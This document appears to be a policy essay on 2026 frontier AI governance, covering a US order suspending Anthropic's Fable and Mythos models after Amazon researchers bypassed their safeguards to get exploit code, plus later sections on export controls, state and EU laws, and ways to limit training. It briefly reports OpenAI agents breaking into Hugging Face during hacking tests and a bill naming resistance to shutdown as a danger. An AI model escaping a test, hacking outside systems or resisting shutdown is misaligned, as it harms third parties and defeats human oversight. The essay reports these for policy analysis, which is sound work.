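Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners, on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that night or the next morning.

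Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unexplained "national security threat". A formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

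The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, under threat of criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg report. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The order still allowed American citizens to use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone.

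Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws, and for one flaw it wrote code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these tests are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get from other models.

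Security experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). More than a hundred security and technology executives asked the government to lift the order, complaining in a letter that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

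Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions. An administration official told Axios that no other model was as dangerous as Mythos, and that the government needed time to strengthen its own defences before any model that dangerous was released. Another source said Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access, but had been "overly confident". In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards Fable had before the order and those it had afterwards, and agreed that both sets were extremely strong.

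The government could have made a better argument than it did. On that Friday nobody outside Anthropic could be sure how much further the bypass went, and a few days without a new model do less harm than a successful attack on a power grid. That argument would justify a short suspension while experts checked the bypass, but not an 18-day suspension, or a rule based on nationality, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass.

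On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable came back the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before.

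Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most important models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint testing. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for rating bypasses. The draft scale is based on how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it leaves for the attacker, and how easily others could find it. Judging by Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. If the scale had been agreed by June, the two sides could at least have argued over specific criteria.

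### Speed, reach and the lack of an appeal

The order shows that a government can stop a hosted model very quickly if it has power over the developer. The same order would have done little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The order also left Anthropic free to train the next version, although its foreign employees couldn't use the newest models in their work.

The same speed made a mistake hard to catch. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations, and asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, who could restore access, and on what criteria (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later explained that a letter of this kind doesn't require sign-off from the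 State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. The Commerce Department could therefore require a licence with less review than it would need to grant one.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. But Fable's users never see its weights or source code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department could argue that distillation lets users extract the model's abilities from its answers, but the rules exempt finished software even if a skilled person could reverse engineer it with much work.

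Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so a court is now less likely to decide whether it had the power to impose them.

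Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute that sets out a fair and transparent process. Such a statute could preserve most of the government's speed. For example, it could let an official suspend a model immediately, require written reasons within a day, and end the suspension after a week unless the government showed its evidence to a judge. Under that rule, the government would have had to defend Amazon's report in court by 19 June or let Fable return.

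### Approved customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order told officials to develop secret tests of models' hacking skills and set a level above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with the government to choose those partners. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*.

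Participation is voluntary, and the order doesn't authorise any mandatory licence to develop or release a model. A White House official cited this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) as proof that companies don't need permission. But the wording only prevents officials from using that section to create a licence, and they keep their powers under other laws, such as the export powers Lutnick used ten days later.

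On 26 June OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the government. OpenAI said it had done so at the government's request and did not want this to become the "long-term default". The Next Web (2026) called it the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. The public got access on 9 July. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration had approved the wider release, while the White House maintained that no approval was necessary.

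A government request is hard to refuse when companies have just seen what happened to a competitor. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a CNBC report that, by mid-July, partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak also needed government approval. The White House again called participation voluntary.

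Representative Lori Trahan objected that officials were choosing customers "company by company" without a law or oversight. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, warned that companies would start competing for political favours instead of customers. Companies may also tell the government less if they fear it will overreact to their reports. Anthropic promised closer cooperation after the June order, but outsiders can't see what a company decides not to report.

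### What present laws require

AI laws can require developers to publish information, let outsiders check it, meet conditions before release, or limit training. The main measures for frontier models mostly require publication and reporting:

| Measure | Which developers it covers | What it requires | Maximum penalty | Start | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict access | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | Information requests; no finding of a breach as of October 2026 |
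| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only with revenue over $500 million | A published safety framework, which the developer must follow; incident reports; protection for whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | A watchdog alleged a breach in February 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with a similar threshold | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 | Not yet in force |
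| US executive order of June 2026 | Models above a secret level of hacking skill | Nothing; early government access is voluntary | None | June 2026 | Not applicable |

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have approved private bodies to certify models. Certification would have been voluntary, with no computing threshold, and certified developers would have had more protection in some lawsuits. Illinois has also considered a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

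Of the laws in the table, the EU's has by far the largest penalties. A company with €20 billion in yearly turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

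The accidents in OpenAI's and Anthropic's hacking tests were a harder case for the AI Act. The AI Office asked both companies for information about their security, outside evaluation and model monitoring. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and many lawyers think it didn't apply. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules don't cover the test itself but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported in October that the Commission had found no violation and imposed no penalty. Even if the Commission's interpretation is right, the law would apply only after the developer had failed to contain the model.

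The version of the New York law that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Negotiations with the governor removed the ban and cut the fines by 90% before the law took effect. Colorado also replaced its broader AI law in May 2026 with one based on giving notice, which dropped many of the safety and testing requirements, according to a privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

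Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, as Keith (2026) notes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The administration had tried to override state laws with an executive order, a proposed policy statement and a task force to challenge them in court, but only a court or Congress could decide whether those laws stand.

The bill with the most bipartisan support is the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would require independent audits, incident reports and ongoing safety assessments. The original version would have stopped states from adding new duties in these areas. In November Trahan, one of the bill's two co-authors, proposed letting stronger state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). She also wants to add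 audits of recursive self-improvement, but her Republican co-author hadn't agreed to her changes by the end of the month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### Whether any of it limits training

The claim that almost no present law limits training is close to correct. No measure in the table caps the size of a training run, slows it down or requires permission to start one, though some affect training indirectly. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10²⁵-operation threshold or learning that it will, so the duty can arise before the model is finished. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These rules give officials information about the period before release, but no power to stop what a developer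 is doing.

Laws that don't regulate AI models directly can have more effect. American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese developers can buy, and therefore how large a model they can train. In November 2026, American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). These measures could slow training by making computing power scarcer, although developers can build elsewhere.

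Some bills would limit training directly. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when people try to shut it down. Which systems the definition covers depends on how many of these criteria a model has to meet, because current models already speed up research, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

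### Tools that could limit training

A limit is useful only if someone can tell when a developer breaks it. The table compares five ways to limit or discourage dangerous training.

| Tool | How a breach could come to light | Effect of cheaper training | Foreign developers | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to train | Audits, cloud records, whistleblowers | More developers need one | Covered only if they train or sell in the country | Can set conditions before publication, not after |
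| Computing threshold | Chip counts, electricity use, training logs | The same threshold catches less capability each year | Same as for a licence | Further training by others is hard to count |
| Chip controls | Customs checks, inspections, chip-location checks | Each smuggled chip becomes more useful | The main target | Don't stop people running small published models |
| Liability | Victims sue | More possible defendants, often with less money | Hard to collect from if they have no local assets | Hard to prove who caused the harm |
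| International agreement | Inspectors and shared intelligence | Limits have to fall over time | Covered if their governments sign | Can ban publication, but can't recall copies |

Computing thresholds are popular because a developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, and because large runs are hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, the number of chips needed for 10²⁶ operations in 90 days is

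10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000.

Each chip might use 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of about 45 megawatts, roughly what 37,000 American homes use. A utility and the chip supplier would notice. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs a tenth as many chips and could be one of many jobs in an ordinary data centre. To detect it, inspectors would need access to the operator's records or a way to get usage data from the chips themselves.

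As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold for training computation becomes less useful for controlling a dangerous ability. By Epoch AI's estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above the EU's threshold, but GLM-4.7, which matched it ten months later with less than a seventh of the computation, was well below. If the computation needed always fell that quickly, a regulator would have to cut the threshold tenfold about every 11 months to keep covering the same abilities. Even if training became only three times as efficient each year, the regulator would have to do this about every two years. A lower threshold would also cover more universities and small companies.

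This is a smaller problem for a law that aims to slow down the frontier, because frontier developers keep using more computing power. But a developer could stay below the limit by calling two stages of training separate runs, which is why California counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold. A developer could also stay below it by getting more out of a model through longer reasoning after training. A computing threshold makes sense for deciding which developers to inspect, and tests of their models' abilities make sense for deciding what those developers may do.

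#### Licences and emergency powers

A licence to train would put the burden on the developer, who would have to describe the planned run, its security and when it would stop. Officials could refuse permission before the dangerous period began. An emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act would let developers train until an official intervened. That avoids delaying hundreds of harmless runs, but the official has to know that something is wrong, and during training usually only the developer knows.

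Incident reports and audits are useful because an official with emergency powers would depend on them. The June order reached Anthropic quickly because Amazon could test the released model and complain about it. Nobody outside the company could have tested a model still in training. Protecting whistleblowers might be the easiest way to learn about problems during training, because a large training run involves many employees who could report them.

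A licensing agency would also need clear criteria to guard against the favouritism that opponents of binding limits fear. The customer lists for GPT-5.6 Sol came from an informal version of licensing.

#### Chip controls

Chip controls reach foreign developers who would ignore an American licence, but they are difficult to enforce. Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, was accused of helping to get restricted chips into China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents investigated for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, and that Commerce didn't put the company on its export blacklist until 23 November 2026. A loophole also let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres until Commerce addressed it with an interim rule on 16 November.

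Governments can also weaken their own controls. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later stopped shipments of the H200, the main chip covered by the policy. If each were as fast as an H100, the approved chips could together carry out about 27 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at the same time. Some members of Congress want to ban such sales permanently through the annual defence bill.

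The controls don't slow American developers. That might suit a country worried about losing a race, but preventing dangerous training anywhere would also require limits in the United States.

#### Liability

Liability doesn't require the government to understand a model's training run. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and a victim such as Hugging Face has a reason to find out who was responsible. Two federal bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue those responsible. Liability could work quite well for accidents like those of 2026, where the developers were rich and the victims could identify them.

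Liability law works poorly for catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but a developer with $100 billion in assets has an expected loss of only $100 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $500 million on removing the danger. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized accidents, but no insurer could cover a trillion dollars either. A developer could also avoid a lawsuit if nobody could trace the harm to its open-weight model.

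#### An international agreement

An international agreement is the only one of these tools that could limit American and Chinese developers in the same way. The draft treaty by MIRI's governance team would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and make owners register any group of more than 16 H100-class chips. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take almost five years to reach the ban's threshold. The draft sets the registration limit this low so that any unregistered group would be too slow to be useful.

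Better training methods would gradually weaken these limits, because each year a developer could build a stronger model with the same 16 chips. The drafters therefore also want to restrict some research into training methods. Such a restriction would be much harder to verify than a ban on large data centres, since a researcher can work out a better method on paper. It would also require governments to interfere with ordinary science, which many supporters of data centre inspections would reject.

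Weights already in circulation are another problem. Inspectors could count the chips used to train or run a downloaded model on a large scale, but they couldn't find every copy. A treaty would therefore protect people better if countries signed it before a dangerous model existed. Even then, signatories would have to stop chips from reaching countries that hadn't signed.

### Using law to support voluntary restraint

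Law can also make companies' own promises more reliable, which requires less technical knowledge from the government. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by its own framework. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Before 2026, such a dispute would mainly have affected OpenAI's reputation, but the state's attorney general can now take it to court.

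A developer can still rewrite its framework under SB 53 if it publishes the new version and explains the change. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, and it did not prevent this. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to break. A legislature could require 90 days' notice before a developer weakens a safeguard, which would give competitors and officials time to respond. To limit vagueness, it could also set minimum contents for every framework.

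Requiring every frontier developer to admit independent evaluators would also help the companies that already do. A developer that lets in outsiders now risks embarrassing reports that its competitors avoid. If all developers had to publish comparable results, a careful company could point to its own as proof of its care.

Finally, Congress could let companies coordinate without fear of antitrust lawsuits. A narrow exemption might allow frontier developers to agree on a delay of up to six months after a serious accident, but forbid them to discuss prices or divide up customers. The exemption could expire after a few years, so companies would have to show it had been used for safety to renew it. Such a law would make it much easier for developers to slow down if they want to, but wouldn't force them to.
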